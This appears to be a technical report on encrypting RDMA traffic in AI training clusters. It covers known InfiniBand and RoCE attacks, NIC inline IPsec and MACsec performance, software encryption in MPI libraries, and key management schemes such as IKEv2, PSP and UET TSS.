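An attacker who can't see the traffic has to guess the keys and numbers in it. In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) found InfiniBand's protections insufficient against attackers both in the network and on the servers. They injected packets by impersonating another machine, accessed memory without permission and disrupted connections.

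Taranov and Rothenberger list ten weaknesses alongside the study's code. Several make guessing easier. For example, NICs generated remote keys with too little randomness or numbered their connections in sequence. Manufacturers could fix these weaknesses with better random numbers, but not the lack of encryption and authentication, which is also on the list.

*NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can forge packets on native InfiniBand. ReDMArk's injection tool worked on RoCE, because an administrator can build arbitrary Ethernet packets in software. It didn't work on native InfiniBand, whose NICs offer no interface for this, so forging packets there had seemed impossible. But an InfiniBand packet identifies only its destination connection, not its source, and the NICs tested let a second program create a connection to the same destination. After working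 out the connection and sequence numbers, an ordinary user on the victim's server could therefore send packets that the receiver couldn't distinguish from the victim's.

The attack also worked on RoCE connections inside IPsec, because the NIC encrypted the attacker's packets along with the victim's. A key that covers all traffic between two servers protects that traffic from attackers on the network but not from other users of the same NIC. A customer who rents whole servers doesn't share the NIC with other tenants, though the host's administrator may still have access to it.

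### Why MACsec and IPsec don't apply

MACsec needs an Ethernet frame and IPsec needs an IP header, but a native InfiniBand packet has neither. The 40-byte header for traffic between subnets is laid out like an IPv6 header, but InfiniBand NICs expect an InfiniBand transport header after it, not IPsec's ESP header. Taranov states in the 2021 workshop talk *sRDMA* that IPsec works only with RoCE, not with native InfiniBand.

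InfiniBand can also carry ordinary IP packets, which the operating system can encrypt with IPsec. But RDMA traffic bypasses the kernel, so this doesn't encrypt it.

A NIC whose datasheet lists IPsec may not support it when the port runs InfiniBand. NVIDIA sells NICs that support both InfiniBand and Ethernet, and its *Features Overview and Configuration*, from an older driver release, lists hardware support for IPsec and MACsec under Ethernet.

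### sRDMA: encryption in the NIC

The most developed proposal for encrypting InfiniBand itself comes from Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2020), in *sRDMA*. It adds a security header behind the transport header:

```
local route 8 | transport 12 | sRDMA 16 | { data } | checksum 4 | checksum 2
```

Three previously unused bits in the transport header indicate that the security header is present and how long its authentication tag is. A program can authenticate only the headers, authenticate the whole packet, or authenticate the packet and encrypt its data. The routing header and checksums keep their usual form, so existing switches should be able to forward the packets, but the NICs would have to change.

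InfiniBand's 24-bit sequence number repeats too soon to serve as a nonce, so in sRDMA both ends keep a 64-bit counter. Each packet carries only the lowest 24 bits, and each end tracks the rest, as with ESP's 64-bit sequence numbers. The counter keeps the nonces unique and lets the receiver reject replayed packets.

In the simplest version, the program installs a separate key for each connection. To save memory, the NIC can instead store one key for a protection domain, a group of connections and memory regions that can be used together, and derive each connection's key from it:

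K(connection) = PRF(K(domain), port addresses and queue-pair numbers of both ends)

PRF stands for pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the domain key. Both ends compute the same result, so they don't need to exchange a key for each connection. According to the slides, IPsec needs 32 bytes for the key and counter of each connection, or 320 KB for 10,000 connections. With a domain key, sRDMA needs 10 bytes per connection plus 16 bytes for the domain key, or about 100 KB in total.

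The key derivation includes both queue-pair numbers, so it should also stop the duplicate connections described in NeVerMore, because their packets would have the wrong key. But one compromised machine exposes every connection in the domain, as with a shared domain key in UET's TSS.

The measured overhead is low, but the test hardware was very different from that of a modern training cluster. According to an abstract on the website of Torsten Hoefler, a co-author, the prototype of Taranov and colleagues reached line rate and added less than 9% to latency. The abstract published by USENIX doesn't include these figures. The prototype ran on Broadcom's Stingray PS225, a SmartNIC with eight Arm processor cores, a cryptographic accelerator and 25 Gb/s Ethernet ports, so the test didn't involve a native InfiniBand NIC. An 800 Gb/s port is also 32 times as fast as one of the card's ports. The added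 16-byte header reduces the useful data rate by about 0.4% when packets carry 4,096 bytes of data.

### Encryption in the message-passing library

A program can also encrypt its messages before handing them to the NIC. This works on any network, needs no new hardware and keeps plaintext away from the NIC as well as the switches. In a confidential VM, the encryption would run inside attested software.

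Naser, Sadeghi Lahijani and colleagues (2020) tested encryption over 40 Gb/s InfiniBand in *Performance Evaluation and Modeling of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications*. They added AES-GCM to a library for the Message Passing Interface (MPI), which scientific programs use much as AI training uses NCCL. When two servers passed 2 MB messages back and forth, encryption added 215% to the time. The average overhead on a set of scientific benchmarks was lower, at 18%, because those programs also spend time computing.

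The same simple method did worse on a faster network. Naser, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *CryptMPI* that one processor thread could encrypt and then decrypt 2.8 GB/s, while 100 Gb/s InfiniBand carried 11.2 GB/s. Encryption added 412% to the time for a 4 MB message.

CryptMPI reduces this by cutting each message into k chunks and encrypting each chunk with several threads. While one chunk crosses the network, the sender encrypts the next. If encrypting a chunk takes time E and sending it takes N, the whole message takes about

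2E + (k − 1) × max(E, N) + N.

When the network is slower than encryption, the total time is kN + 2E. Sending the message in plaintext would take kN, so encryption adds only 2E, the time to encrypt the first chunk and decrypt the last. With eight chunks of 512 KB and eight threads, the added time fell from 412% to 13.3%. When two pairs of processes shared the link, it fell to 0.3% because the link had become the bottleneck.

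When a message is split into chunks, each chunk has its own valid tag, so an attacker could reorder or drop chunks. CryptMPI therefore derives a new key for each message from a random seed, numbers the chunks in their nonces and marks the last one.

Neither library is ready for confidential training. The earlier one encrypts several collective operations, but not all-reduce. CryptMPI's application tests left all collective operations unencrypted. Even so, encryption increased the running time of one benchmark by 20% and another by 4.5% on a 100 Gb/s Omni-Path cluster with over 100 servers. In a ring all-reduce, the server would have to decrypt the incoming data for each GPU, have that GPU add its own values, and encrypt the result before passing it on.

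The CPUs would also have to encrypt and decrypt data as fast as the network carries it. In the CryptMPI tests, each thread encrypted large messages at about 5.8 GB/s. At that speed, a GPU that sends and receives 100 GB/s in each direction would need 18 threads for encryption and 18 for decryption, assuming that total speed rose in proportion to the number of threads. The processor used in the tests dates from 2017, and newer ones would need fewer threads, but the data would still have to go through CPU memory.

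Key setup is another weakness. The earlier library has its key written into the source code. In CryptMPI, each process sends a public key over the network without proving its identity, and the first process uses that key to encrypt the shared keys. Naser and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can alter packets can substitute their own keys, and a cloud operator can alter packets. Both papers also leave replayed messages out of scope.

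Taranov's talk raises a broader objection to encryption above the network. The receiving NIC performs an RDMA write without involving the CPU, so a forged packet reaches memory before any software can check its authentication tag. A program could limit the damage by letting the NIC write only to ciphertext buffers and checking each message before using it. An attacker could then disrupt the run but not insert false gradients.

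### The position in 2026

*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) names several proposed mechanisms for encrypting InfiniBand traffic, including sRDMA, and says that none is widely available. The Microsoft Research paper, which is about isolating software that processes confidential data, describes a system that used RoCEv2 with IPsec instead.

That probably still holds, but there is little evidence from 2026. In May 2026, *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* said that high-end RDMA NICs offer built-in encryption, but did not say whether this includes InfiniBand. The paper's prototype is no substitute, because it encrypts RoCEv2 packets in a programmable Ethernet switch and leaves traffic between the server and the switch in plaintext. It also produces no authentication tags, encrypts identical 16-byte blocks to identical ciphertext, and reached only 1.9 Gb/s. Support for payload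 encryption remains unconfirmed for the latest InfiniBand NICs and switches and for the latest revision of the specification.

An operator planning a new cluster for confidential training should therefore choose Ethernet, unless the InfiniBand supplier can document encryption for the exact NIC and firmware. The documentation would need to show that the NIC encrypts the data in RDMA writes while the port runs InfiniBand, that the switches never hold the keys, and that the port still runs at full speed. Device attestation or encrypted firmware wouldn't be enough, since neither encrypts the packets.

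Operators with existing InfiniBand clusters have fewer options. Even if their NICs can switch to Ethernet, their InfiniBand switches can't, so changing protocol means replacing much of the network. Encrypting in software may be acceptable for smaller jobs that send little data between servers, but it would rule out adding up gradients in the switches with SHARP, one of the reasons to buy InfiniBand. To train at full speed on such a cluster, the customer has to trust whoever runs the network, even if every server has confidential VMs and GPUs.

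## How does a network card encrypt RDMA at line rate, and how fast has it been measured?

On an Ethernet cluster, the network card (NIC) has to encrypt RDMA traffic itself, because the packets never pass through the CPU or the operating system. Many current NICs encrypt inline, passing each packet through a cipher circuit between the RDMA engine and the port. The fastest independent measurement of RDMA inside IPsec is nearly 86 Gb/s, on a 100 Gb/s card. NVIDIA now advertises 800 Gb/s, but no independent test of encrypted RDMA at 400 or 800 Gb/s appears to be public.

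### Sending and receiving a packet

The steps below are for IPsec ESP on NVIDIA's NICs, whose Linux driver is open source. To send a packet:

1. The RDMA engine reads a work request, fetches the data from memory and builds a complete RoCEv2 packet, as it would without encryption.
2. The NIC compares the packet with its flow tables, which are lists of rules that link header values to actions. Zhang (2023), in *net/mlx5*, a change to NVIDIA's driver, added a rule that forwards all outgoing RDMA traffic to the IPsec table. The rules in that table match on IP addresses and point to a security association.
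3. The NIC loads the association, which includes the AES key, a 4-byte secret salt, the SPI and the last sequence number it used.
4. It increments the sequence number and forms a 12-byte nonce from the salt and an 8-byte value, normally a counter, which the packet will carry in readable form.
5. It inserts the ESP header, adds the trailer and corrects the length and protocol fields of the IP header.
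6. The cipher circuit encrypts the packet and computes the tag. The NIC appends the tag and transmits the packet.

If a packet is lost, the RDMA engine rebuilds it with the same RDMA sequence number. The copy also goes through steps 2 to 6, so it gets a new ESP sequence number and a new nonce.

The receiving NIC reverses the process:

1. It recognises an ESP packet by the protocol number in the IP header, and finds the association from the SPI, the protocol and the destination address.
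2. If replay protection is on, it checks the sequence number against its window.
3. It rebuilds the nonce from the stored salt and the 8 bytes in the packet, decrypts the packet and recomputes the tag.
4. If the tags differ, it drops the packet. If they match, it removes the ESP header, trailer and tag.
5. It checks whether the decrypted packet is RoCEv2 and, if so, passes it to the RDMA engine. Zhang added this rule in a companion patch.
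6. The RDMA engine handles the packet as if it had arrived unencrypted.

The tag comes at the end of the packet, so a NIC has to hold the decrypted data until the whole packet has arrived. A packet with 4,096 bytes of data takes about 330 nanoseconds to arrive at 100 Gb/s and about 41 nanoseconds at 800 Gb/s. Waiting for the tag adds little delay if the NIC already waits for the packet's checksum.

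MACsec can use the same arrangement with a different table. In *net/mlx5*, Haddad (2023) added a path from the RDMA engine to the card's MACsec table.

### Crypto offload and packet offload

Linux can offload IPsec to a NIC in two ways, crypto offload and packet offload, and only packet offload covers RDMA. *XFRM device*, Nelson and Romanovsky's kernel guide for driver developers, describes both. In crypto offload, the kernel chooses the security association and inserts the ESP headers, and the NIC only encrypts. On the receiving side, the NIC decrypts and the kernel removes the headers. In packet offload, which NVIDIA calls full offload, the packet leaves the kernel in plaintext and the NIC does everything else.

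According to Nelson and Romanovsky, IPsec in software can reduce a 10 Gb/s link to less than 1 Gb/s. Crypto offload speeds up ordinary traffic considerably, but it depends on the kernel preparing every packet, and the kernel never handles RDMA packets. RoCE can therefore use IPsec only with full offload, according to NVIDIA's *IPsec Full Offload*. The administrator still gives the kernel the keys and rules, and the driver copies them to the card.

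With packet offload, the NIC has to track how much each key is used as well as encrypt packets. The kernel normally counts the packets and bytes sent with each key and requests a new key when the count reaches a limit. It can't count packets that bypass it, so the NIC and its driver have to count them and notify the kernel when a limit is near.

If a NIC rejects a crypto offload request, Linux can still encrypt the traffic in software, though slowly. Packet offload has no such fallback. And if no rule on the card matches the RDMA traffic, RDMA programs can still send packets, which leave in plaintext.

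In February 2023, Romanovsky's *Please pull mlx5-next changes* asked the Linux kernel's network maintainers to merge the code that routes RoCEv2 through IPsec, and they agreed. NVIDIA now requires Linux 6.6 or later for this feature. It lists support on BlueField-2, ConnectX-6 Dx, ConnectX-6 Lx and ConnectX-7, expects newer cards with encryption hardware to have it, and excludes the plain ConnectX-6. For an older system running Linux 6.1, the instructions in *IPSec RDMA using ConnectX-6 DX*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, include patching the driver's source code and rebuilding it.

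### What limits the speed

AES-GCM suits fast hardware because a circuit can process many parts of a packet at once. For the i-th 16-byte block of plaintext, the ciphertext is

C(i) = P(i) ⊕ AES(key, nonce ‖ i + 1),

where ‖ joins two values. No block depends on the one before it. With a 128-bit key, AES applies ten rounds of scrambling, so a circuit with one stage per round can hold ten blocks and finish one in every clock cycle.

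The tag is a running calculation, which looks harder to speed up. If X(i) are the blocks it covers and H is a value derived from the key, each step is

Y(i) = (Y(i − 1) ⊕ X(i)) × H,

where × is multiplication in a finite field. Written out for four blocks, this becomes

Y(4) = X(1)H⁴ ⊕ X(2)H³ ⊕ X(3)H² ⊕ X(4)H.

A circuit that has the powers of H ready can do all four multiplications at once, so designers can reach higher speeds by adding circuits. An 800 Gb/s port handles 6.25 billion 16-byte blocks a second in each direction, so a chip with a 1 GHz clock would need at least seven AES pipelines for sending and seven for receiving.

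*RoCE BALBOA*, from ETH Zurich, demonstrated encrypted RDMA at the link's full speed of 100 Gb/s on a programmable chip. The design processes 512 bits, or four AES blocks, per clock cycle at 250 MHz, which gives 128 Gb/s. The cipher added ten clock cycles of delay, which the paper gives as 25 nanoseconds, although ten cycles at 250 MHz would take 40. On a server, 16 processor cores encrypting in software reached about 3.6 GB/s, or 29 Gb/s, partly because they had to wait for a signal that data had arrived. The cipher used 5% of the chip's logic, compared with 3.4% for the whole RDMA engine.

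BALBOA's result doesn't fully carry over to AES-GCM, because the design uses AES in ECB mode, which has no nonce and no tag.

Encryption is much slower without a cipher circuit. The programmable switch in *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* has none, so it looks up each AES round in tables and sends the packet back through its pipeline for the next round. Each 16-byte block takes 10 passes, so a packet with 128 bytes of data takes 80 passes and one with 4,096 bytes would take 2,560. The prototype reached its 1.9 Gb/s with 128 bytes of data per packet.

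Memory is another limit. The NIC has to look up the association for every packet, and at 800 Gb/s a full-size packet arrives every 42 nanoseconds. On-chip memory is fast enough but small. BALBOA's tables, for example, hold the state of 500 connections by default. The NIC has to fetch any associations that don't fit on the chip from slower memory. If a fetch takes a microsecond, about 24 more packets arrive before it finishes, and the NIC has to store them or process them out of order.

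Such cache misses are unlikely in a ring all-reduce, which needs few associations, and more likely in models that send tokens to many GPUs. Published tests use few associations, so they provide little evidence about how these misses affect speed.

Many data center network cards also have a general-purpose processor. Traffic that falls back to it slows down sharply, as measurements on NVIDIA's BlueField-2 show.

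### Measurements at 100 and 200 Gb/s

The most informative test of commercial hardware is in *Securing InfiniBand Networks with End-Point Encryption* (Diamond, 2022), a master's thesis from the US Air Force Institute of Technology. Despite its title, the encrypted RDMA traffic was RoCEv2. Diamond connected two workstations with BlueField-2 cards at 100 Gb/s and tested RDMA reads, writes and sends with packet sizes from 256 to 4,096 bytes, running each configuration 45 times. Before measuring, Diamond placed a third machine between the two to confirm that the packets were encrypted.

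RoCEv2 reached nearly 86 Gb/s with IPsec in hardware. Plaintext was only slightly faster, so encryption probably caused little of the gap to 100 Gb/s. The test used one pair of machines, so it did not measure performance with large numbers of keys.

The same cards were much slower at encrypting ordinary Ethernet traffic. Plaintext reached 99 Gb/s, but IPsec stayed below 5 Gb/s, even with the encryption hardware switched on. Diamond attributes this to a configuration that sent every packet through the operating system on the card's Arm processor before it reached the cipher circuit, while RDMA traffic bypassed that operating system.

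Diamond also ran the encryption on the Arm cores. Six cores reached just under 10 Gb/s using AES in a mode without authentication tags. The same program without the encryption reached a little over 40 Gb/s, so moving the packets through the processor was enough on its own to lose more than half the bandwidth.

*Securing InfiniBand Networks with the Bluefield-2 Data Processing Unit* (Diamond, Graham and Clark, 2022) reports nearly 16 Gb/s with encryption, but that test used TCP, ran on older workstations and skipped NVIDIA's tuning tool. Diamond's RDMA result on the same type of card is more than five times as high, so the TCP figure doesn't show the limit of the cipher circuit. BALBOA's designers cite the TCP figure as evidence that the encryption hardware on BlueField cards can't fill the network link. They also cite their own initial research, but give no figures from it.

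These cards may still have a real limit. NVIDIA warns of a "potential bandwidth limitation" on BlueField-2 and ConnectX-6 Dx when an application uses 100 Gb/s or more and much of that traffic is IPsec. Its guides give no figure and refer customers to the release notes. NVIDIA's *IPsec Crypto Offload* repeats the warning, so the limit isn't specific to RDMA.

The best figures at 200 Gb/s come from Chelsio's test of its own product. *Accelerated Inline IPsec Communication with T7* (2026) reports up to 183 Gb/s for receiving and 176 Gb/s for sending. A server with a 200 Gb/s port exchanged data with two clients through 32 IPsec connections. The packets were at most 1,500 bytes long, and at that size the headers alone limit the useful rate to about 185 Gb/s, so the receiving side ran at practically the full speed of the port.

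However, the test used TCP traffic, and Chelsio's commands request crypto offload, in which the kernel builds the packets. The test is good evidence that a commercial cipher circuit can run AES-GCM at 200 Gb/s. The T7 supports RoCEv2, but the test didn't cover the path that RDMA would take.

### Cards that send plaintext

A wrongly configured card can lose most of its speed and still not encrypt. In *IPSec RDMA using Bluefield-3*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user describes two servers with BlueField-3 cards, connected through a switch. With IPsec offload configured, ordinary traffic ran at 10–20% of line rate and RDMA at less than 10%. The user had the switch copy one server's traffic to a third machine and found no ESP packets there, with the RDMA packets crossing the network in plaintext.

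NVIDIA's support staff replied that the missing ESP packets indicated that offload had failed, and posted a sample configuration. The sample may have contained a mistake, because its commands request `offload dev`, which in standard Linux means crypto offload, while RDMA needs `offload packet dev`. In *RDMA Encryption on BlueField-3*, a second user followed the guide and reported the same loss of speed and visible plaintext. That user also asked whether the encryption hardware could match a 100 Gb/s link, and received only links to documentation.

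Neither thread establishes why the traffic slowed down. The new rules may have moved it from the hardware path to the card's processor, as in Diamond's Ethernet test. The figures shouldn't be read as BlueField-3's encryption speed, because no traffic was encrypted in the first case and probably none was in the second.

The second case is less certain because the user captured packets on the card's own processor. With packet offload, the cipher circuit encrypts packets after they leave the software on the card or server, so that software can see plaintext even when encryption works. A capture from the cable or a mirrored switch port is better evidence. NVIDIA also provides counters on the card for the packets IPsec has handled.

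Setup is easy to get wrong because the card's internal switch must be in a particular mode and the administrator has to create the IPsec tables before adding other offloaded rules. NVIDIA also allows IPsec on virtual functions, which let one card appear as several NICs. Each VM can then have its own keys, which avoids the weakness that Taranov and colleagues found when several users shared a card's IPsec rules.

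NVIDIA's sample configuration for RoCE isn't safe to copy into production, even though it requests the right kind of offload. It uses the same key and salt in both directions, which risks repeating nonces. It also sets no replay window.

### Claims at 400 and 800 Gb/s

On its developer site, NVIDIA advertises inline encryption at up to 800 Gb/s for its SuperNICs, with hardware support for IPsec and PSP. Its slides for the Hot Chips conference, *ConnectX-8 800G SuperNIC* (2025), list "line rate network encryption". For Vera Rubin racks, which include BlueField-4, NVIDIA says its DOCA software platform provides end-to-end encryption at up to 800 Gb/s without using the server's CPU, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

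The claims are plausible, since AES-GCM can run on many circuits in parallel. But they omit the packet sizes, the number of security associations, and whether the traffic was RDMA, all of which a buyer would need to know. They also leave unclear whether a card can encrypt 800 Gb/s while decrypting another 800 Gb/s, as a training run requires. ConnectX-8 offers its 800 Gb/s as InfiniBand or as two 400 Gb/s Ethernet ports, so IPsec at the full rate would have to use both Ethernet ports.

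A SuperNIC datasheet from NVIDIA (2025) lists inline IPsec, MACsec and PSP, and PNY's datasheet *NVIDIA ConnectX-9 SuperNIC* lists AES-GCM acceleration for IPsec, TLS and PSP. Neither list shows which of these protocols can protect RDMA, or at what speed.

| Source | Hardware | Port speed | Traffic | Useful data rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BALBOA | Programmable chip | 100 Gb/s | RoCEv2, AES without tags | Full link speed |
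| Diamond | BlueField-2 | 100 Gb/s | RoCEv2 in IPsec | Nearly 86 Gb/s |
| Diamond and colleagues | BlueField-2 | 100 Gb/s | TCP in IPsec | Nearly 16 Gb/s |
| Chelsio, own product | T7 | 200 Gb/s | TCP in IPsec | 183 Gb/s in, 176 Gb/s out |
| NVIDIA, claim only | SuperNICs, BlueField-4 | 800 Gb/s | Not specified | "Up to 800 Gb/s" |

### Marvell's MACsec design

Inavolu and Hasan's 2026 design adds MACsec to RDMA on Marvell OCTEON DPUs that a cluster already has. The DPU encrypts in hardware, but software on its processor builds the RDMA packets, so the speed of the whole path can differ from that of the cipher circuit.

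Setup begins when a program on the server registers memory for RDMA. The server's driver passes the request to the DPU, which allocates a shadow buffer of the same size in its own memory and registers it with SoftRoCE, the software version of RoCE in its Linux kernel. The program receives the shadow buffer's address and remote key and gives them to its peer, so the peer's RDMA writes will arrive in the DPU's memory first. The program also gets a queue pair on the server that stands in for the real one on the DPU.

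To send data:

1. The program posts a work request to its queue pair on the server.
2. The DPU copies the data over PCIe from the server's memory into the shadow buffer.
3. A background program on the DPU takes the request and posts it to the real queue pair.
4. SoftRoCE builds the RoCEv2 packets in software.
5. The packets pass through the DPU's MACsec block, which encrypts them with AES-GCM, and leave through the port.

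The receiving DPU decrypts the packets, SoftRoCE writes the data into the shadow buffer, and the DPU copies it to the server. Each transfer therefore needs an extra copy at both ends. This design spares the server's CPU, but the DPU's processor has to handle every packet, which would be about 3 million packets a second at 100 Gb/s with 4,096 bytes of data in each.

The slides use the phrase "802.1AE line-rate with rdma traffic" but give no throughput for the design, with or without encryption, and omit the result of the standard RDMA bandwidth test used in the demonstration. "Line-rate" can therefore only describe the MACsec block. The copies and the software could keep the whole path well below that speed, as they did on BlueField-2. However, OCTEON's processor is different, and Diamond's figures don't predict its performance.

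With this approach, programs written for ordinary RDMA run unchanged. Inavolu and Hasan also extended Kubernetes, which many clusters use to place jobs on servers, so that a job can request a device with both RDMA and MACsec. The approach could suit jobs with modest bandwidth needs, but the data sits in plaintext in the DPU's memory, and MACsec exposes it again in every switch, so the customer would have to trust both the DPU and the switches.

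## How do thousands of nodes get their keys and renew them?

A NIC that can encrypt at line rate still needs keys that its peers have and the network's operator doesn't. IPsec normally negotiates keys for each pair of machines, MACsec for each cable, and PSP for each connection. UET TSS gives one secret to a whole group. The choice affects how much memory the NICs need, how much traffic one stolen key exposes, and how much work it takes to replace a broken server.

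### How many keys a cluster needs

A draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes training clusters growing to tens of thousands of accelerators. In a cluster of 24,576 GPUs, each with its own NIC, the number of possible pairs is

24,576 × 24,575 / 2 = 301,977,600,

or about 302 million. A security association covers only one direction, as a talk on PSP at the Netdev conference points out. A NIC that communicates with all the others therefore needs 2 × 24,575 = 49,150 associations. Their 256-bit keys alone take up 1.6 MB, and a 1,024-bit replay window for each sender adds 3.1 MB.

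Real training traffic uses far fewer pairs. In a ring, each GPU sends data to one neighbour and receives it from the other. Acknowledgements flow back the opposite way, so the NIC needs two associations per neighbour, or four in total. In a binary tree, a GPU exchanges data with one parent and at most two children, which takes up to six. Pipeline parallelism adds the GPUs that hold the previous and next layers.

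Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, need the most associations. If the experts are spread over 64 GPUs, each GPU may send to the other 63. A GPU that takes part in one ring, one pipeline and one expert group has at most 2 + 2 + 63 = 67 peers and needs at most 134 associations. The cluster then has about 823,000 active pairs, or 0.3% of the possible number.

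Pairwise keys are therefore practical for a single long run with a fixed layout. They are harder to manage in a cluster that constantly starts new jobs on different sets of servers, because each job creates new pairs.

### IKEv2: a negotiation for each pair

Internet Key Exchange version 2 (IKEv2) is the usual way to set up IPsec. Two machines, A and B, exchange four messages:

1. A sends a list of ciphers, a random number and a newly generated Diffie–Hellman public value.
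2. B chooses a cipher and replies with its own random number and public value. Each side combines its own private value with the other's public value and gets the same secret, which an eavesdropper can't compute. Both derive keys from it and encrypt the remaining messages.
3. A sends its identity and proves it, either with a digital signature and certificate or with a code computed from a pre-shared key. The proof covers A's first message, so nobody in the middle can have swapped the public values unnoticed.
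4. B checks the proof and sends its own.

In the last two messages, the two sides also agree on which traffic to protect. They then derive two keys, one for each direction, and install the two associations in their NICs.

NVIDIA's *East-west Overlay Encryption*, a guide to an older release of its BlueField software, describes how to manage keys with strongSwan, an open-source IKEv2 program that runs on the card's Arm processor. A configuration file lists the two endpoints' addresses, the ciphers and how the endpoints authenticate each other. The guide offers three authentication methods, which scale very differently.

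With pre-shared keys, the cluster needs either a separate secret for each pair of nodes or one common secret, which would let any node impersonate any other. With self-signed certificates, each node needs a copy of every peer's certificate. With a certificate authority, a node in principle needs only its own certificate and the authority's, so this is the only one of the three methods that suits thousands of nodes. But whoever controls the authority can issue a certificate to their own machine, so a customer who distrusts the cloud operator can't let the operator run the authority.

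The negotiations also take processor time. If each one took 2 milliseconds, a NIC would need 49 seconds to negotiate with all 24,575 others, but only 0.13 seconds to negotiate with 67 peers.

### MACsec Key Agreement: a key for each cable

MACsec Key Agreement (MKA) runs between the ports at the two ends of a cable. In the IEEE's terms, the ports form a secure connectivity association, and each port sends over its own one-way secure channel. The procedure is as follows:

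1. The administrator gives both ports a long-term key, or the ports obtain one by logging in to an authentication server.
2. Each port derives two further keys from it, one to authenticate MKA messages and one to encrypt the session keys inside them.
3. The ports announce themselves every two seconds and choose one of their number as key server, according to priorities that the administrator sets.
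4. The key server generates a session key, encrypts it and sends it to the other port.
5. Both ports prepare to receive with the new key, and then start sending with it.

Both directions use the same session key. The nonce includes the sender's channel identifier, so two ports with the same packet number still produce different nonces.

The number of keys grows only in proportion to the cluster's size. A three-level fabric with full bandwidth at every level has about one cable per NIC at each level, or 3 × 24,576 = 73,728 cables, and each NIC needs a key only for its own cable. But the switches hold the keys too, so MKA can't keep traffic secret from whoever controls the switches.

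### PSP: keys that the receiver recomputes

With PSP, the receiver issues the key. For A to send to B:

1. B's NIC generates a random device key, M, which software can't read out.
2. B's software requests a key for the connection. The NIC chooses an SPI, computes K = KDF(M, SPI), and returns both K and the SPI. KDF stands for key derivation function, which produces new keys from an existing one without revealing it.
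3. B's software sends K and the SPI to A over a channel that is already secure.
4. A encrypts its packets with K and writes the SPI in each header.
5. B's NIC reads the SPI, recomputes K from M and decrypts the packet.

A's NIC issues a separate key for traffic in the other direction. PSP doesn't specify how to do step 3. The Linux kernel documentation suggests starting with TLS and then switching to PSP.

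B's NIC stores only M and its predecessor. A has to store a key for each receiver, but it can keep them in ordinary memory. According to Google Cloud, software can pass the encryption state to the NIC with each outgoing packet. A delay in fetching a key matters less when sending, because an outgoing packet can wait, while a receiver that falls behind may have to drop packets.

PSP saves memory, but it doesn't reduce the work of setting up keys. If every NIC had to reach every other NIC, the NICs' software would have to deliver about 604 million keys, one for each direction of each pair. Google designed PSP to allow a separate key for each transport connection, so the number rises if two GPUs open several connections.

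K also passes through software at both ends, where an operator who controls the host could copy it. Some NICs may let the host request the key for any SPI. According to the Linux documentation, drivers for such cards should replace the device key twice at start-up, so that keys known to the previous operating system stop working. On a confidential server, only the confidential VM should be able to request keys from the NIC.

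### UET TSS: a shared secret for each job

TSS gives all the NICs in a job, or in several jobs, the same secret. A manager, which can be part of the software that launches jobs, sets up the group:

1. It creates a secure domain and gives it a number that all the NICs can use.
2. It assigns each NIC an identifier that is unique within the domain, or uses the NIC's IP address.
3. It sends each NIC the domain key and the other settings.
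4. It makes sure that every NIC has the current settings before any of them starts to send.

The NICs can then derive the key for any packet without contacting one another. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's specification defines three ways to do so, where ‖ joins values:

```
Direct:   K = domain key
Cluster:  K = KDF(domain key, "U1", epoch ‖ rekey ‖ source)
Server:   K = KDF(domain key, "U2", epoch ‖ 0 ‖ destination)
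```

In direct mode, every node encrypts with the domain key. Cluster mode suits training better because each sender gets its own key and any receiver can compute it from the sender's identifier. The epoch and rekey values let the key change over time.

Server mode is for a server with many clients, such as a storage system. The server holds the domain key but gives each client only the key derived from that client's identifier. The client can therefore exchange data with the server but can't read other clients' traffic. In cluster mode, every member holds the domain key and can compute every sender's key, so members can read each other's traffic.

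By default the KDF makes three calls to AES-CMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into 128 pseudorandom bits. Two of the outputs form the 256-bit key, and the third supplies a mask for the nonce. All NICs have to combine the outputs in the same order. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026) correct the pseudocode for this step to match the reference software, so a NIC built from the earlier text could have derived keys that didn't match those of its peers.

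Only direct mode is mandatory, so buyers need to check that a NIC supports cluster mode. Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)* describes a circuit design that derives keys in hardware and keeps the domain keys in on-chip memory. The two key slots for each domain take up only 64 bytes.

The key manager holds the secret that protects the entire job. If the cloud operator runs the key manager, the operator can decrypt any traffic it captures. A confidential cluster therefore needs a key manager under the customer's control that checks each machine before giving it a key.

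### A similar proposal for IPsec

IPsec may get a comparable scheme. *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Xia, Jiang and Yue, 2026) proposes an extension to a planned successor of ESP. Its listed uses include high-performance computing clusters and AI computing. Xia and Jiang work at Huawei, and Yue works at China Mobile.

The operator provisions each node with one or more root keys, from which all authorised nodes compute the same master secret. For each packet they then derive

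data key = KDF(master secret, label, context, length).

The context contains at least a group identifier, a device or connection identifier, and an epoch. If both directions use the same root keys, the context must also include the direction. The receiver reads or infers these values from the packet, so it doesn't need to store a key for each connection.

Xia and colleagues describe AI clusters with several trusted domains joined by DPUs or switches. These devices would decrypt traffic from one domain and re-encrypt it for the next. This limits how far each root key spreads, but it brings back plaintext in the middle of the network.

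The draft isn't ready to implement. Version 03, from July 2026, leaves open the exact KDF, packet format and negotiation details, and has no general method of replay protection for stateless receivers. It was an individual submission, not a document of the IETF's IPsec working group, and it expires on 4 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. It also depends on ESP's successor, which is still a draft.

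### How long a key can last

At the 24.4 million packets a second of a busy 800 Gb/s port, a 32-bit packet counter runs out after

2³² / 24.4 million ≈ 176 seconds.

With 256 bytes of data per packet instead of 4,096, the sender would run out of nonces in about 16 seconds, even allowing for the headers. It needs a new key before then to avoid reusing them.

A longer counter solves this problem but leaves another. The more data a sender encrypts under one AES-GCM key, the better an attacker's chances of learning something from the ciphertext. During the development of TSS, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium agreed on a limit between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets per key, depending on the assumptions about the attacker. At full speed these limits come long before a 48-bit or 64-bit counter runs out:

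| Limit | Packets | Time at 24.4 million packets a second |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cipher limit | 2²⁷ | 5.5 seconds |
| 32-bit counter | 2³² | 176 seconds |
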